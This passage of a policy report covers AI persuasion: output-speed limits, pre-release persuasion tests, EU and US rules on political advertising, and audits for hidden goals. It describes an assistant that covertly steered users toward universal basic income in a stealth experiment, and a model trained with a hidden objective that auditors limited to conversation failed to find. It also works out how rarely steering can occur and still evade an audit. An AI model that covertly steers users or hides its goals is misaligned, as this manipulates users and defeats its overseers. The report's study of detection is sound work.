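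A platform or AI supplier could also limit how quickly and how much a chatbot writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, holding the AI to human speed and length reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, or about 30%. Unlike an accuracy check, this limit works just as well on one-sided arguments that use only true facts. But it would make the chatbot worse at explaining a tax form, so it suits only particular uses, such as campaign texting.

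### Measurement: persuasion tests and audits

A company can measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. One version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than its predecessor. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test with about 800 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Paying all 1,600 participants £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost about £6,400.

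The test has to resemble real use. OpenAI used to compare its models' written arguments with replies on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, but a model is more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. The test should also cover what someone determined to persuade could add to the model. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to raise a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, so a test of the original model would have understated the effect by about a third. This matters more for open models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

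Auditing a supplier for hidden instructions is harder, because the auditor has to find something that may appear only rarely. In the experiment on stealth persuasion, the assistant mentioned universal basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. If an auditor's test conversations triggered it equally often, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention would be

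$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.034)} \approx 87$$

If the supplier steered only 2% of users, and the auditor's test accounts matched the real mix of users, the number would rise to about 4,400. A single mention of basic income would not prove steering, since an ordinary assistant brings it up too, so the auditor would need to compare the answers with those of a clean version.

Auditors' access to a model makes a large difference to whether they can find a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Outside auditors of a commercial assistant can usually only talk to it too. Publishing the instructions a company gives its assistant,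 as xAI did after Grok's inflammatory posts, helps only if outsiders can confirm that the public version runs on them.

Approved researchers, journalists and civil society groups can request data on spending and targeting for political advertisements in the EU, and usually receive it within a month. The data doesn't include the results of a campaign's own experiments, so outsiders can learn whom the campaign tried to reach, but not how well its message worked or whether it outperformed a more honest version.

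### Could strict rules suppress legitimate advocacy?

Meta's ban covers "social issue" advertising as well as election advertising, so a charity may be unable to pay for a post about clean water policy. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) warned that the regulation would have unintended consequences for think tanks and NGOs.

When a strict ban is weakly enforced, a sender that follows it gives up paid reach to a rival that ignores it. In Hungary, for example, politicians and organisations linked to three parties ran 457 advertisements on Facebook in six weeks at the start of 2026, according to Liberties. Fidesz and its affiliates ran 456 of them, and its main challenger, Tisza, ran none, though Tisza may have had reasons other than the ban for not advertising.

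Advertising bans also favour those who can get attention for free. Who Targets Me argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* that the disappearance of online advertising probably helped the far-right AfD in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt, though it didn't decide the election. This is hard to verify from one result, but the mechanism is plausible because a small or new group without followers has few ways besides advertising to reach strangers online.

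The regulation didn't require platforms to leave, so Google and Meta are partly to blame. Who Targets Me thinks both companies would probably have stayed if the law had only required transparency and checks on advertisers' identity. That would have kept the archives open but allowed more targeting. This looks like a good trade, because tailoring usually adds little to an ad's persuasiveness.

American courts are stricter about laws that restrict speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content because it restricted too much protected speech, including satire. The AI Act tries to avoid this problem by exempting lawful persuasion, and the Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly. A charity that argues its case openly and accurately is unlikely to break the ban, even if an AI system wrote every word.
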